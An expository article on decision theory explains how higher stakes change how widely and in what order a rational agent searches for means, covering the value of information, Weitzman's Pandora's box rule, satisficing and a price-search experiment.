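# High stakes and how widely a rational agent searches for means

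## Why higher stakes should widen the search for means

Decision theory studies how an agent, such as a person, firm, animal or computer program, should choose between actions when it is unsure what each will lead to. Textbook problems usually list the available actions. Outside the textbook, the agent has to draw up the list itself, which takes time, money or thought, so it must first decide how long to search. Economists, statisticians and computer scientists have studied that decision since the middle of the twentieth century. Their standard answer is that an agent should search more when it stands to gain more, so an agent that cares more about an outcome should look harder for ways to reach it.

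A *means* is a course of action that could bring about the outcome the agent wants. The *stakes* are the difference in value to the agent between getting that outcome and not getting it, and raising the stakes multiplies that difference. The *breadth* of a search is the number of distinct means the agent examines before acting, and its *depth* is the effort the agent spends on each. A patient who asks five surgeons one question each searches broadly, while one who questions a single surgeon for an afternoon searches deeply. In machine learning, value usually takes the form of a *reward*, a number that a program receives and is designed to maximize, so raising the stakes means multiplying the program's rewards. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions, often a probability for each action in each situation.

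### Considering a means and trying it

An agent can examine a means by considering it (thinking about it or simulating it) or by trying it (carrying it out in the world). Brian Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge* (1990), gives an example of trying from an Abbott and Costello film. Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment. When he is asked at the last minute whether he is sure it is dry, he says yes, he lit it a little while ago to make sure. Lighting the match showed that it was dry but also used it up.

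Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting Computations*, point out that simulating an action usually takes about the same amount of computation whether the action is good or terrible, while trying a terrible action for real brings its consequences. Algorithms designed for real trials therefore avoid actions that have looked poor so far. Hay and colleagues argue that this is the wrong bias for a program that is only running simulations, since another simulation may show that a poor-looking action is better than it seemed. Such algorithms also have no rule for when to stop simulating and act. Tuisov (2026), in *Search as Computation Allocation*, makes the same distinction and excludes from the theory any step that changes the world during the search.

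The calculations below are about considering means. They also apply to trying means, but only when the agent can still go back to its other means after a failed trial. Some trials are ruinous and make that impossible.

### What an examination is worth

The *value of information* is the expected gain from choosing after learning something instead of choosing now. Ronald Howard developed the idea into a theory in 1966.

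An agent knows that one means will succeed with probability 0.6. It has not examined a second means, but there is a 0.2 chance that this one succeeds with probability 0.9 and a 0.8 chance that it succeeds with probability 0.3. Examining the second means would reveal which probability is correct, but would reduce the agent's payoff by 5. Success is worth S and failure is worth nothing, so the stakes are S.

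Without the examination, the second means succeeds with probability 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42, so the agent does better to stay with the first, which has an expected value of 0.6S. With the examination, the agent switches to the second means if the result is favorable and otherwise stays with the first, for an expected value of 0.2 × 0.9S + 0.8 × 0.6S = 0.66S. The information is therefore worth 0.06S.

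So the examination is worthwhile only when 0.06S exceeds 5, that is, when S exceeds about 83. At S = 50 the agent would give up 5 for an expected gain of 3, while at S = 500 the expected gain would be 30. Only the stakes differ between these cases; the quality of the means and the agent's confidence in them are the same. High stakes make the examination sensible even though, four times in five, it will only confirm the choice the agent would have made anyway.

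Information of this kind never has negative value, leaving aside the resources spent to get it. I. J. Good proved this in 1967, though Skyrms found a version in unpublished notes that Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s. An agent that chooses now must pick one means to cover every possible finding. An agent that learns first can pick the best means for each finding, so its average result across the findings is at least as good as any single means would give. It can always ignore what it has learned and choose as it would have before. The gain is greater than zero if there is any chance that the finding will change the choice.

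Skyrms lists the theorem's conditions. The information must be free, and getting it must leave the options as they were, which is where Costello went wrong. The agent must also be certain that it will revise its beliefs correctly and then choose the best means given those beliefs. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, collects cases that violate these and some less obvious assumptions. In one, a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography does better not to learn who the murderer is, since knowing would spoil the novel. In another, a reliable predictor has filled two boxes according to whether the agent will look out of the window, so looking is bad news about the boxes. Theorists also disagree about agents whose probabilities are imprecise. Some decision theories allow such agents to turn down free evidence, and *Can free evidence be bad?* (2016) prefers theories that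 merely permit this to theories that require it. Few searches for means resemble any of these cases, since asking three builders for quotations, for example, does not alter the roofs they would build.

### Multiplying the payoffs

If every payoff is multiplied by the same positive number k, each average in the calculation is multiplied by k, and so is the best of them. The value of information therefore also grows by the factor k. If V is its value at the original stakes and c is the cost of the examination, the agent should go ahead when kV > c, or equivalently when V > c/k. Making the outcome ten times as important has the same effect on the decision as cutting the cost of the examination to a tenth. *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (2026) relies on this equivalence for a decision maker who bears a cost for more precise information, and proves, under a symmetry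 assumption, that larger payoffs make the correct choice more likely.

The rule extends from single examinations to whole search plans. The plan that is best at high stakes must lead to decisions at least as good on average as the plan that is best at low stakes, or the agent would have had no reason to switch when the stakes rose. It must also use at least as many resources on average, or the agent would have preferred it at low stakes too. So if the resources needed for each examination stay the same as the stakes rise, higher stakes never reduce the resources a rational agent expects to use on search. If all examinations need equal resources and each reveals a new means, an agent that uses more resources searches more widely.

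How much more widely the agent should search depends on what is left to find. Suppose it has a large supply of unexamined means like the one above and must decide in advance how many to examine. The first adds 0.06S. The second adds only 0.048S, because the first may already have turned out well, and each one after that adds a fifth less than the one before. It is worth examining one at S = 100, nine at S = 500, twelve at S = 1,000 and nineteen at S = 5,000. The tenfold increase in stakes from S = 500 to S = 5,000 only about doubles the number worth examining.

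Stigler (1961), in *The Economics of Information*, found the same pattern for a shopper. If half the sellers of an article ask $2 and half ask $3, the lowest price a buyer can expect to find is $2.50 after one seller, $2.25 after two and $2.125 after three. The saving from one more visit is the fall in that price times the quantity the buyer wants. If each further visit costs a dollar, someone buying ten units should see three sellers and someone buying a hundred should see six. Stigler's rule was to search until the cost of another unit of search equals its expected return, and he concluded that people search more for goods on which they spend more.

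Stigler (1984) later remarked that most economists after him preferred to let the searcher decide after each finding whether to continue. If the agent in the example can do this, examining the next means is still worth 0.06S after it has examined a dud. Once S is above 83, it should therefore continue until it finds a good one, which takes five examinations on average whether S is 100 or 5,000. So when the prospects are identical, the stakes determine whether the agent searches but not how long it searches. Higher stakes widen the search by degrees only when the prospects differ. For example, a means with a 0.05 chance of being a 0.9 means is worth 0.015S to examine, which covers the cost of 5 once S reaches about 333. Very high stakes mostly add means of this sort, which the agent would otherwise have dismissed as unlikely to work.

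However, the algebra treats new and familiar means alike. V can be the value of a first look at one means or a fifth look at another, and k multiplies it either way. In the model of strategic games tested in *Cognitive sophistication and deliberation times*, a player takes another step of reasoning whenever its value outweighs the mental effort required. The model therefore predicts that higher incentives lead to deeper reasoning. The rule implies a wider search only if further looks at the familiar means soon stop teaching the agent much and unfamiliar means are within reach. Whether these conditions hold depends on the problem.

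Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, built the rule into language models that had to identify something by asking yes-or-no questions. Before each question, the model estimated how far the answers would improve its final guess, and it asked only if the improvement was worth more than a fixed cost per question. A correct guess earned 1 point when the target was one of 100 animals and 10 points when it was one of 15 diseases. When the cost rose from 0.01 to 0.05, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash cut its average number of questions from 8.48 to 4.20 for animals, but only from 7.63 to 6.99 for diseases. This difference is in the direction that V > c/k predicts, but the evidence is modest because the tasks differ in more than their stakes and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 hardly responded to the cost in either. Each question also bears on many candidates at once, so the counts measure how much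 the models searched but not how widely.

### Where larger stakes change little or nothing

Adding the same amount to every payoff has no effect. If an agent will receive 1,000 whatever happens, and 50 more if it succeeds, the 1,000 is part of both the value of choosing now and the value of choosing later, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The stakes are still 50. Likewise, an agent that loses 500 if it fails and gains nothing if it succeeds has stakes of 500, the same as an agent that gains 500 if it succeeds and loses nothing if it fails.

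Higher stakes may not justify a wider search if the cost of searching rises with them. If the examination in the example costs a tenth of S, it costs 5 at S = 50 and 50 at S = 500. The agent should refuse it in both cases because the gain, 0.06S, is always less than 0.1S. Costs of this kind are common. Stigler observed that time is worth more to people with larger incomes, who are often the people making the larger purchases, and delay can do more harm when the matter is urgent.

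The known means may also be so good that there is little room for improvement. If its success probability is 0.89 instead of 0.6, the unexamined means has a 0.2 chance of being better, and only by 0.01. Examining it is then worth 0.002S, which exceeds the cost of the examination only when S is above 2,500. If the known means succeeds with probability 0.9 or more, the examination is worth nothing at any stakes, because no finding could improve the choice. Hay and colleagues prove a bound of this type for an agent that can run repeated simulations of one unknown means, whose success rate is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the known means succeeds with probability λ and a simulation costs c as a fraction of the stakes, the best policy runs at most λ(1−λ)/c − 3 simulations. When c is 0.01, the maximum is 21 simulations if λ is 0.6, 6 if it is 0.9, and none if it is 0.99.

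A "strong preference" can mean caring strongly about the outcome, which multiplies the value of information, or strongly preferring one means to the others, which reduces it. According to *The Value of Information and Intensity of Preference*, information is worth most when the agent is indifferent between its options. This holds in the example, where the value peaks at 0.096S when the known means succeeds with probability 0.42, the same as the unexamined one. An agent can therefore be desperate to succeed and still have no reason to search for other means, if it is already convinced that it knows how.

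When stakes rise, an agent that looks only one step ahead may fail to widen its search for a different reason. Suppose it can choose between the unknown means in Hay and colleagues' model and a known one that succeeds with probability 0.7. One successful simulation would raise its estimate for the unknown means from 1/2 to 2/3, which is still below 0.7. A single simulation therefore can't change the choice and is worth zero, even when the stakes are multiplied by k. Two successes in a row would raise the estimate to 3/4, which is enough to change the choice. If S = 500 and each simulation subtracts 5 from the payoff, running one simulation, and a second if the first succeeds, would add an expected 8.3 through a better choice and subtract an expected 7.5. The agent would not run even the first simulation, because it values that simulation at zero.

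Finally, k multiplies value to the agent, which is different from multiplying money. If someone with $1,000 values wealth by its logarithm, a prize of $5,000 is worth about 4.4 times as much to them as a prize of $500. An experiment that multiplies a cash prize by ten has therefore raised the stakes by an unknown factor, probably less than ten. A similar difficulty arises in measuring the value of information. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* notes that, within a single problem, the price an agent would pay for information and the expected utility it would gain from it are sure to rank sources of information alike only if the agent's utility function is linear or exponential.

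### Stopping at good enough

All of this assumes that an agent can quantify the value of searching further, which Herbert Simon doubted real agents can do. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he distinguished the alternatives open to an agent from the smaller set that it "considers". He supposed that the agent goes through this smaller set one at a time and takes the first alternative that meets its *aspiration level*, the payoff that it counts as satisfactory. This is *satisficing*, though the paper does not use the word. Satisficing can greatly reduce the work of searching. Simon estimated that sixteen moves from the middle of a chess game allow about 10^24 variations, and found that a player who looked for a clearly winning line, without asking whether it was the best one, had to examine fewer than 100.

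Satisficing makes no firm prediction about stakes. Simon's example is a house seller who will accept $15,000. If every offer doubles and the seller's minimum stays the same, the house sells sooner, so larger payoffs shorten the search. If the minimum doubles too, the search takes as long as before. It lengthens only if the minimum rises faster than the offers. In Simon's account, this minimum, or aspiration level, rises when satisfactory alternatives are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. An agent may also respond to difficulty by widening the set of alternatives it considers, but that difficulty can arise at any stakes.

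The two views are closer than they look, because Simon granted that there would be an optimal degree of persistence if payoffs and the cost of discovering alternatives were measurable on one scale. In his appendix he works out the best acceptance price for the house, but notes that the seller would need virtually complete information about future offers to compute it. *Cost-Benefit Analysis in Reasoning* (Alaoui and Penta, 2022) sets out the properties an agent's decision to stop thinking must have to be described as weighing costs against benefits. The scaling rule holds only for agents whose decisions have those properties, and whether those of people and machines do is an empirical question.

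## Weitzman's boxes: which untested means to examine first

An agent with several unexamined means has to decide which to examine first as well as how many to examine. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, solved a general version of this problem. His solution implies that higher stakes can change the order of a search as well as its breadth, so that the agent examines long shots earlier. These are means that will probably fail but would be worth a great deal if they worked.

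### The problem and the rule

A searcher, whom Weitzman calls Pandora, faces several closed boxes, each containing a prize. For each box, she knows the cost of opening it and the probability of each possible prize size, but not the actual size. She opens boxes one at a time, in any order, and can stop whenever she likes. She pays for every box she opens and keeps only the best prize she has found.

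The boxes can stand for job openings, shops or, here, means. Opening a box reveals everything about it at a fixed cost, so Pandora can't choose how closely to examine it. She decides only how many boxes to open and in what order. She can still take any prize she has already found. Opening a box can therefore represent either considering a means or trying it, as long as she can still use her other means after the trial.

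Weitzman's example is a research department looking for a cheaper way to make a product. The alpha process costs 15 to develop and takes one period, and it will save either 100 or 55 with equal probability. The omega process costs 20 and takes two periods, and it will save 240 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. The firm would use only one of them. The department should develop omega first, even though alpha is cheaper, quicker and less risky, and its average saving is higher. At an interest rate of 10 percent per period, starting with omega and turning to alpha if omega fails is worth 56.3, while the best plan that starts with alpha is worth 55.9. Developing alpha alone is worth 55.5, and developing omega alone is worth 19.7.

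To find the right order, Weitzman gives each box a *reservation value*, the payoff in hand at which Pandora is indifferent between stopping and opening that box. Leaving waiting time aside, the reservation value z is the solution of

c = E[max(X − z, 0)],

where c is the cost of opening the box, X is the prize inside and E means the average over the possible prizes. The right-hand side is the amount that opening the box would add, on average, to a payoff of z that Pandora already has. If a box pays R with probability p and otherwise nothing, and is worth opening at all, then z = R − c/p.

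Pandora should always open the closed box with the highest reservation value, and stop once her best prize exceeds the reservation value of every box still closed. Each reservation value depends only on its own box, so with ten boxes she can do ten small calculations instead of comparing more than three million possible orders.

Much of what makes a box look attractive or unattractive does not affect its reservation value, z. Shifting probability among prizes smaller than z leaves it unchanged, because Pandora would not give up z for any of them. Spreading the prizes more widely around the same average never lowers z and often raises it, because Pandora gains from the larger prizes and can pass up the smaller ones. Weitzman concluded that boxes with a small chance of a large prize "should be prime candidates for early investigation", even though they may be less likely to supply the prize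 Pandora ends up keeping.

Weitzman proved the rule by taking a plan that opens some other box first and showing that Pandora would gain by moving the box with the highest reservation value to the front. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023), a survey of later work, credits Kleinberg and colleagues with a new interpretation almost forty years later. Suppose an investor offers to pay all the opening costs. In return, whenever Pandora keeps a prize larger than its box's reservation value, she hands over the excess. By the definition of z, the excess is worth c on average if she keeps every such prize, and less if she sometimes leaves one behind, so the investor can at best break even on average. The most Pandora can get from any box is the smaller of its prize and its reservation value. The average of the largest of these capped prizes is therefore a ceiling on what the two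 can earn together, and hence on what Pandora could earn alone.

Weitzman's rule reaches that ceiling. Pandora opens boxes in descending order of reservation value, so a prize that exceeds its own box's reservation value also exceeds that of every closed box. She stops and keeps any such prize, so the investor breaks even. She also never stops while a closed box might contain a larger capped prize than the one she has.

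### What larger prizes change

If every prize is k times larger and the opening costs stay the same, dividing the equation for z by k gives the original equation with c/k in place of c. Larger prizes therefore have the same effect as lower opening costs, as in the previous section. Every reservation value rises relative to the prizes, so a find that would end the search at low stakes may not end it at high stakes.

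Suppose box A pays 60 with probability 0.5, box B pays 100 with probability 0.1, and each costs 5 to open. A's reservation value is 60 − 5/0.5 = 50 and B's is 100 − 5/0.1 = 50, so Pandora can start with either. If the prizes are ten times larger and each box still costs 5 to open, the reservation values are 590 for A and 950 for B, so she should start with B.

| Prizes multiplied by | A's reservation value (original units) | B's reservation value (original units) | Best plan | Average number of boxes opened |
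|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | below 0 | below 0 | open neither | 0 |
| 0.25 | 20 | below 0 | open A only | 1 |
| 0.8 | 47.5 | 37.5 | open A, then B if A is empty | 1.5 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | either order, stopping at a prize | 1.5 or 1.9 |
| 10 | 59 | 95 | open B, then A if B is empty | 1.9 |

B overtakes A because of the term c/p. Pandora would have to open ten boxes like B, on average, to find one prize, at a total cost of 50. That is half of B's prize at the original stakes but only a twentieth of it when prizes are ten times larger. As the stakes rise further, the cost matters less, and each box's reservation value approaches the largest prize it could contain, however improbable.

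The order matters little in this example. With prizes ten times larger, starting with B is worth 360.5 and starting with A is worth 360. If Pandora starts with A, she will go on to B whatever she finds, since even 600 is less than B's reservation value of 950. *Recent Developments in Pandora’s Box Problem* explains a similar reversal in the same way. One time in ten, starting with B saves her the cost of opening A. Starting with A and stopping if she finds 600 would be a worse mistake, since that plan is worth only 342.5, although she would be right to stop on finding 60 at the original stakes.

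When all boxes cost the same to open, higher stakes never reduce the average number that Pandora should open. This follows from the earlier result that higher stakes never reduce the resources a rational agent expects to use. When costs differ, however, higher stakes may lead her to spend more on fewer boxes. Suppose box C costs 60 to open and certainly contains 100, while box D costs 2 and contains 50 with probability 0.5. Their reservation values are 40 and 46, so Pandora opens D first and opens C only if D is empty. On average, she opens 1.5 boxes and spends 32. If the prizes are ten times larger, she opens only C and spends 60.

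Long shots also come last if their prizes are no bigger than those of the other boxes. Weitzman considers a search in which every successful box yields the same prize R, as when someone is looking for a lost object. The reservation value is then R − c/p, and the best order runs from the highest probability of success per dollar to the lowest, whatever R is. This fits an agent that wants a single outcome, which each means either achieves or doesn't. Raising the stakes makes more long shots worth examining, but only after the likelier means have failed. A long shot comes first only if it would deliver something better than the likelier means would, such as a full cure instead of partial relief.

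### Deadlines, learning and accidents

The case for starting with a long shot depends on being able to try something else if it fails. Weitzman notes that his rule does not determine which boxes to pick when Pandora can open only some of them. If she has time for just one, she should choose A over B at any stakes that justify opening a box, because A's average prize is three times as large. An emergency that raises the stakes and shortens the time may therefore favor the safer means.

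Weitzman also assumes that the prizes are independent. If they are related, Pandora learns something about the other boxes by opening one, which is a reason to open it early, but Weitzman knew of no simple rule for using that information except in elementary cases. The assumption that Pandora knows how probable each prize is seems less important. Adam (1999), in *Learning while Searching for the Best Alternative*, showed that reservation values still give the best order and stopping point for a large class of ways of learning these probabilities during the search. People may not search quite this way. In an experiment by Casner, in *Learning while shopping*, subjects' reservation values fell as they learned, as the theory predicts, but many subjects began by holding out for a high payoff to learn what was on offer.

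The rule depends heavily on whether opening a box can destroy the prizes already found. In a footnote, Weitzman allows for a catastrophic accident that ends the search and wipes out the rewards. Suppose opening B carries a one-in-ten chance of such an accident. With prizes ten times larger, B's reservation value drops from 95 to about 45 in the original units, and no increase in the stakes can raise it above about 47. The rule then puts A first at any stakes that justify opening it. Larger prizes cannot outweigh the danger because Pandora also has more to lose. The rule applies no such penalty to a means that harms only other people, because a prize measures only what the agent values.

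The loss from waiting also grows with the prizes, which limits how far higher stakes can raise a reservation value. In the research example, omega's reservation value is 58 and alpha's is 56. If the savings were ten times larger, these values, divided by ten for comparison, would be 111 and 81, so higher stakes still favor omega. However large the savings became, the values on this scale could never pass 117 and 83, even though the largest possible savings are 240 and 100.

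### Choosing a box without opening it

Pandora must open a box before she can keep its prize. Real agents can often adopt a means without examining it first, as when a student accepts a place at a school without visiting. Doval (2017) added this option in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box* and found that it can change both the order in which she opens boxes and her rule for when to stop.

With one box and a fallback payoff, the agent should keep the fallback if it is above the box's reservation value, and take the box unopened if the fallback is below what Doval calls the *backup value*. Opening the box is worthwhile only when the fallback is between these values, because the contents might then change the agent's choice. For box A, the range runs from 10 to 50. With prizes ten times larger, it runs from 1 to 59 after dividing payoffs by ten to match the original scale, so higher stakes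 widen the range at both ends.

When there are several boxes, it may be more useful to keep a safe one as a fallback than to open it. In one of Doval's examples, a student can visit either of two schools at a cost of 0.25 per visit. School A is worth 1, 2 or 5 to the student, with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, and school B is worth 0 or 3 with equal probability. The reservation values are 4 for A and 2.5 for B, so under Weitzman's rule the student would visit A first. But the best plan is to visit B first, because if B is worth 0, the student can accept A without visiting it, since A is certain to be better. When Doval adds a third school, the order of the later visits depends on what the student finds on the first visit.

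The option to take a box unopened also limits how far higher stakes can widen a search. If Pandora can take boxes A and B unopened, she should take A straight away when prizes are less than about 0.7 times their original size. At higher stakes she should open B and, if it is empty, take A without looking. She never needs to open A, because once B turns out to be empty she has nothing else to choose. She therefore opens at most one box, however large the prizes become. Doval also identifies cases in which Weitzman's order still applies. In one such case, all boxes have the same opening cost and the same average prize, and they can be ranked by how widely their prizes are spread.

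Lykopoulos, Voucharas and Xefteris, in *Pandora’s Rules in the Laboratory*, tested whether people respond to this difference. Sixty subjects played 100 rounds each, choosing between a risky box with a 25 percent chance of containing 100 coins and a safer box with a 50 percent chance of containing an amount that varied from 41 to 99 coins. They knew these figures and paid 20 coins for each box they opened. Half of the subjects could keep only a box they had opened, so they should have started with the risky box when the safer one's possible prize was less than 60 coins. The other half could open one box and then take the other unopened, so they should always have started with the risky one.

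The first group opened the risky box first in 31 percent of rounds, and the second group did so in 76 percent. The 31 percent is almost exactly what the rule implies for amounts spread evenly between 41 and 99, but only because mistakes in both directions roughly cancelled out. The first group chose the right box to start with in 74 percent of rounds and made every move correctly in only 58 percent. The second group made every move correctly in 75 percent of rounds, and in 82 percent over the last fifty. The first group's estimated switching point was 67 coins instead of 60.

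People therefore roughly follow the rule, at least with two boxes and stated odds. The experiment does not show how they respond to stakes, because the risky box's prize and the opening cost never changed. If both prizes doubled, then under the rule the first group would start with the risky box as long as the safer one offered less than 80 coins in the original units.

### Thinking of the means in the first place

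Pandora starts with all her boxes in front of her. Simon's distinction between the alternatives open to an agent and those it considers points to an earlier step, in which the agent has to think of means to examine. Kalis, Kaiser and Mojzisch (2013) observe in *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research* that a person could do an almost infinite number of things at any moment but sees very few of them as options. Del Missier, Visentini and Mäntylä (2015) point out in *Option generation in decision making* that the agent may never evaluate a promising option if its list is too narrow.

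In principle, Pandora could treat thinking as another box. Suppose an hour's thought costs 5 and has a 0.2 chance of turning up a new box like B, which would cost another 5 to open. If she has nothing in hand, the hour is worthwhile once prizes are more than three times their original size. So higher stakes should lead her to add boxes to her list as well as search further through it. But she would need to know how likely she is to think of something and how good it would probably be.

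In *How we know what not to think*, Phillips, Morris and Cushman (2019) reviewed research on which actions people consider by default, and found that these tend to be both likely to occur and generally valuable. In *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*, Morris, Phillips and colleagues then separated an option's general value from its value in the case at hand, in nine experiments with 3,972 people. In one experiment, participants imagined that they had just had dental surgery and needed to avoid food that was moist, chewy or full of seeds. They had 30 seconds to choose a dinner, and then listed every dish that had come to mind. They rated 66 percent of these dishes above the midpoint for general liking, but only 49 percent above it for suitability to the restrictions. Of the dishes they chose, 85 percent were above the midpoint for suitability.

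Habit influenced which options people thought of even when it didn't help. In other experiments, participants learned to associate each month of the year with a number of points, then had to name a month whose third letter comes late in the alphabet. Months that had earned more points came to mind more often, although the points were now irrelevant. People asked to name the dinner they would least want thought of dishes they liked over six times as often as people choosing the dinner they most wanted thought of dishes they disliked.

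These findings suggest that people may be slow to think of the long shots that Weitzman's rule favors at high stakes. Box A pays 30 on average and box B pays 10, so people who recall means by their average past value would think of A first, even when B has the higher reservation value. This is an inference, since none of the nine experiments varied how much people had to gain. People also showed some tendency to think of the worst-paying months more than middling ones, so an extreme result may make an option easier to remember.

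People typically reported thinking of two to four options, and more when they had longer to decide. High stakes could therefore lengthen the list if they lead people to take more time. Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends on what people give up by taking it. Morris and colleagues simulated an agent with 1,000 possible actions and 1,025 units of time. Evaluating an action in the present situation took one unit, and carrying one out took 25. Except when past value was a perfect guide to present value, the agent earned most by evaluating only the 2 to 12 actions with the best past records. The agent earned no rewards while it was thinking, so multiplying every reward by ten would also have multiplied the rewards lost to thinking by ten and left the best number of actions to consider unchanged.

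## Searching shops for a lower price: an experiment that varied only the stakes

Comparing prices is one of the simplest kinds of search, so it is a good way to test whether higher stakes widen a search in practice. A shopper who could save more money should visit more shops, as long as each visit takes the same effort. *Search Costs and Context Effects* (Karle, Kerzenmacher and colleagues, 2025) reports an online experiment that multiplied all prices by up to seven and kept the effort of finding them the same. Online workers visited about as many shops at the highest prices as at the lowest. Students visited more shops when prices were higher, but the increase was much smaller than the theory implies.

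### What ordinary purchases can't show

Economists often infer the cost of searching from when shoppers stop, since someone who passes up one more price quote presumably values the time and trouble at more than the expected saving. These inferred costs rise with the price of the product. Three studies that Karle and colleagues list put the cost of one more search at $1.35 for books, $8.70 for computer memory chips and more than $47.30 for electricity contracts, although buyers could look up prices for all three online.

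There may be good reasons for this. Electricity contracts are more complicated than books, and buyers may be warier of an unknown seller when spending more. People who make expensive purchases may also have more valuable time. If so, search costs rise with the stakes, and the theory no longer predicts a wider search.

The reason may also be psychological. In 1980, the economist Richard Thaler asked readers to imagine that they were about to buy a radio for $25 when a friend told them a store ten minutes away had it for $20. He then asked about making the same trip to save $5 on a $500 television. People are typically more willing to make the trip for the radio.

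### The experiment

Karle and colleagues removed the ordinary reasons by asking people to buy an imaginary product from any of 100 online shops. Every price within a stated range was equally likely at every shop. To see a shop's price, participants had to type a 16-digit code, which they could not copy and paste. They could then buy there, go back to a shop they had already visited, or try another. They had about four days to finish and could take breaks. Each participant received a budget equal to the top of the price range and kept whatever they did not spend.

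The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four price ranges. For workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, the ranges were $2–$4, $6–$12, $10–$20 and $14–$28. For students at the University of Innsbruck, they ran from €4–€8 to €28–€56. In both groups, the largest possible saving was seven times as great in the highest range as in the lowest, but typing the codes took the same effort.

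Few experiments isolate the stakes so well. The cost of examining a shop did not rise with the possible saving, there was no pressing deadline, and participants knew the odds. The only thing to learn about a shop was its price, so checking the same shop twice was pointless, and anyone who wanted to search harder had to examine more shops.

### The square-root law

Suppose that prices are equally likely to fall anywhere between a and b, and that typing a code costs the shopper c in time and trouble. The shopper has found a price of r and is considering one more visit. The chance that the next shop is cheaper is (r − a)/(b − a), and if it is, the average saving is (r − a)/2. The shopper is indifferent when the expected saving equals the cost:

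c = (r − a)²/(2(b − a)).

The solution, r = a + √(2c(b − a)), is the *reservation price*, the counterpart of the reservation value in Weitzman's problem. The shopper should buy from the first shop that charges r or less. Each shop does so with probability √(2c/(b − a)), so the expected number of visits is

√((b − a)/(2c)).

If typing a code costs €0.14, a student facing prices between €4 and €8 should accept €5.06 or less, which takes 3.8 visits on average. With prices between €28 and €56, the student should accept €30.80 or less, which takes 10 visits on average. Multiplying the stakes by seven therefore multiplies the expected number of visits by √7, or about 2.6, and this factor is the same for people with high and low search costs. Search grows more slowly than the stakes because when a shopper becomes picky enough to double the expected number of visits, the expected saving from one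 more visit falls to a quarter of what it was. A shopper who fixes the number of visits in advance, as in Stigler's model, should also increase it roughly in proportion to the square root of the stakes.

A shop's price can nearly always be beaten, whereas each means in the earlier example was either good or a dud. Higher stakes therefore make the shopper harder to satisfy.

### What the participants did

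In each price range, about 84 percent of participants visited at least one shop. The table shows how many shops these participants visited.

| Stakes relative to the lowest range | Online workers: average (median) | Students: average (median) | Predicted growth in visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 (1) | 7.0 (5) | 1.0 |
| 3 | 3.3 (1) | 9.6 (5) | 1.7 |
| 5 | 2.6 (1) | 10.2 (6) | 2.2 |
| 7 | 3.5 (1) | 11.5 (6) | 2.6 |

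Under the square-root law, the online workers' average should have risen from 2.9 to 7.7 and the students' from 7.0 to 18.5. The online workers' actual increase was small enough to be due to chance, but the students' was not. The students' figures are the same in *Search Costs and Diminishing Sensitivity* (2022), an earlier version of the paper, and in the published article's online appendix, which uses the students to check the online workers' results. A third group, from the research site Prolific, averaged 2.9 visits in both the lowest and the highest range.

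The result for online workers has held up. Düll, Karle and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Search Cost Models*, used the same code-typing task with new workers on Mechanical Turk. The workers made an average of 10.5 visits when prices were $3–$6 and 10.6 when prices were $15–$30, with a median of 2 in each case. The law predicts that the average would more than double at the higher prices.

A few heavy searchers account for much of the students' increase. In the highest range, 3 of the 119 students who searched visited all 100 shops, and without them the average would have been about 9.2. Heavy searchers shouldn't be ignored, since the theory implies that people with very low search costs should search the most. But the typical student responded very little to the sevenfold increase in the stakes. The median rose only from 5 to 6, whereas the law predicts a rise to about 13.

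However, whether participants kept searching depended partly on the prices they found. Among online workers in the highest range, those who stopped after one shop had found an average price of $20.61 there, while those who went on had found $22.54. Participants were no more selective when there was more to save.

### Judging savings by proportion

If the online workers weighed savings against effort as the theory assumes, their behavior implies that typing a code cost them $0.42 in the lowest range and $3.79 in the highest. Karle and colleagues also estimated this cost directly by multiplying the time each worker took per code by the worker's stated hourly earnings on Mechanical Turk, which gave an average of $0.16. A code took about 85 seconds, so $3.79 per code works out to about $160 an hour, while the workers said they usually earned about $7 an hour.

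Karle and colleagues explain the gap by supposing that people judge a saving relative to the prices around it. In one version, *diminishing sensitivity*, a saving of a given size feels smaller when the price is higher. The shopper treats a price p as if it were

v(p) = (p^(1−γ) − 1)/(1 − γ),

where γ measures how far sensitivity diminishes. When γ is 0, savings count in full. As γ approaches 1, v(p) approaches the logarithm of p and only percentage savings matter, so a fall from $4 to $3 counts the same as a fall from $28 to $21. A shopper with γ = 1 would search equally long in all four price ranges. The estimates of γ are 0.98 for the online workers and 0.42 for the students.

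In the other version, *relative thinking*, a saving feels smaller when the range of possible prices is wider. The shopper divides every saving by (b − a)^ρ, where ρ plays the same role as γ. The equation for the reservation price then implies that raising the stakes sevenfold should multiply visits by 7^((1−ρ)/2). This factor is 2.6 when ρ is 0 and 1 when ρ is 1. For the students, Karle and colleagues estimate ρ at 0.46, which implies 1.7 times as many visits, close to the actual 1.6. For the online workers, the estimate is 1.14, which is not reliably different from 1.

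To separate the two versions, Karle and colleagues gave some Prolific participants prices between $26 and $28. These participants could save at most $2, as in the $2–$4 range, so by the standard theory they should have searched just as much. They searched slightly less carefully, capturing 63 percent of the possible saving compared with 71 percent in the $2–$4 range. When the researchers fitted both versions together, they estimated γ at 0.16 and ρ at 0.91, which suggests that the width of the range mattered more than the level of prices. They warn that this may not hold in ordinary shopping, where people seldom know the exact range.

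With diminishing sensitivity included, the estimated cost of a code for online workers is $0.17, almost the same as the direct estimate of $0.16. Karle and colleagues count this match in favor of their account, but it depends on the unit of currency. When γ is 1, the model's estimate depends only on the ratios between prices, so it would be 0.17 whether the prices were in dollars or cents. Reading it as 17 cents assumes that people give a saving its full value when the price is exactly one dollar. A single value of γ also yields similar costs in all four price ranges, between $0.14 and $0.19, which is better evidence for the account.

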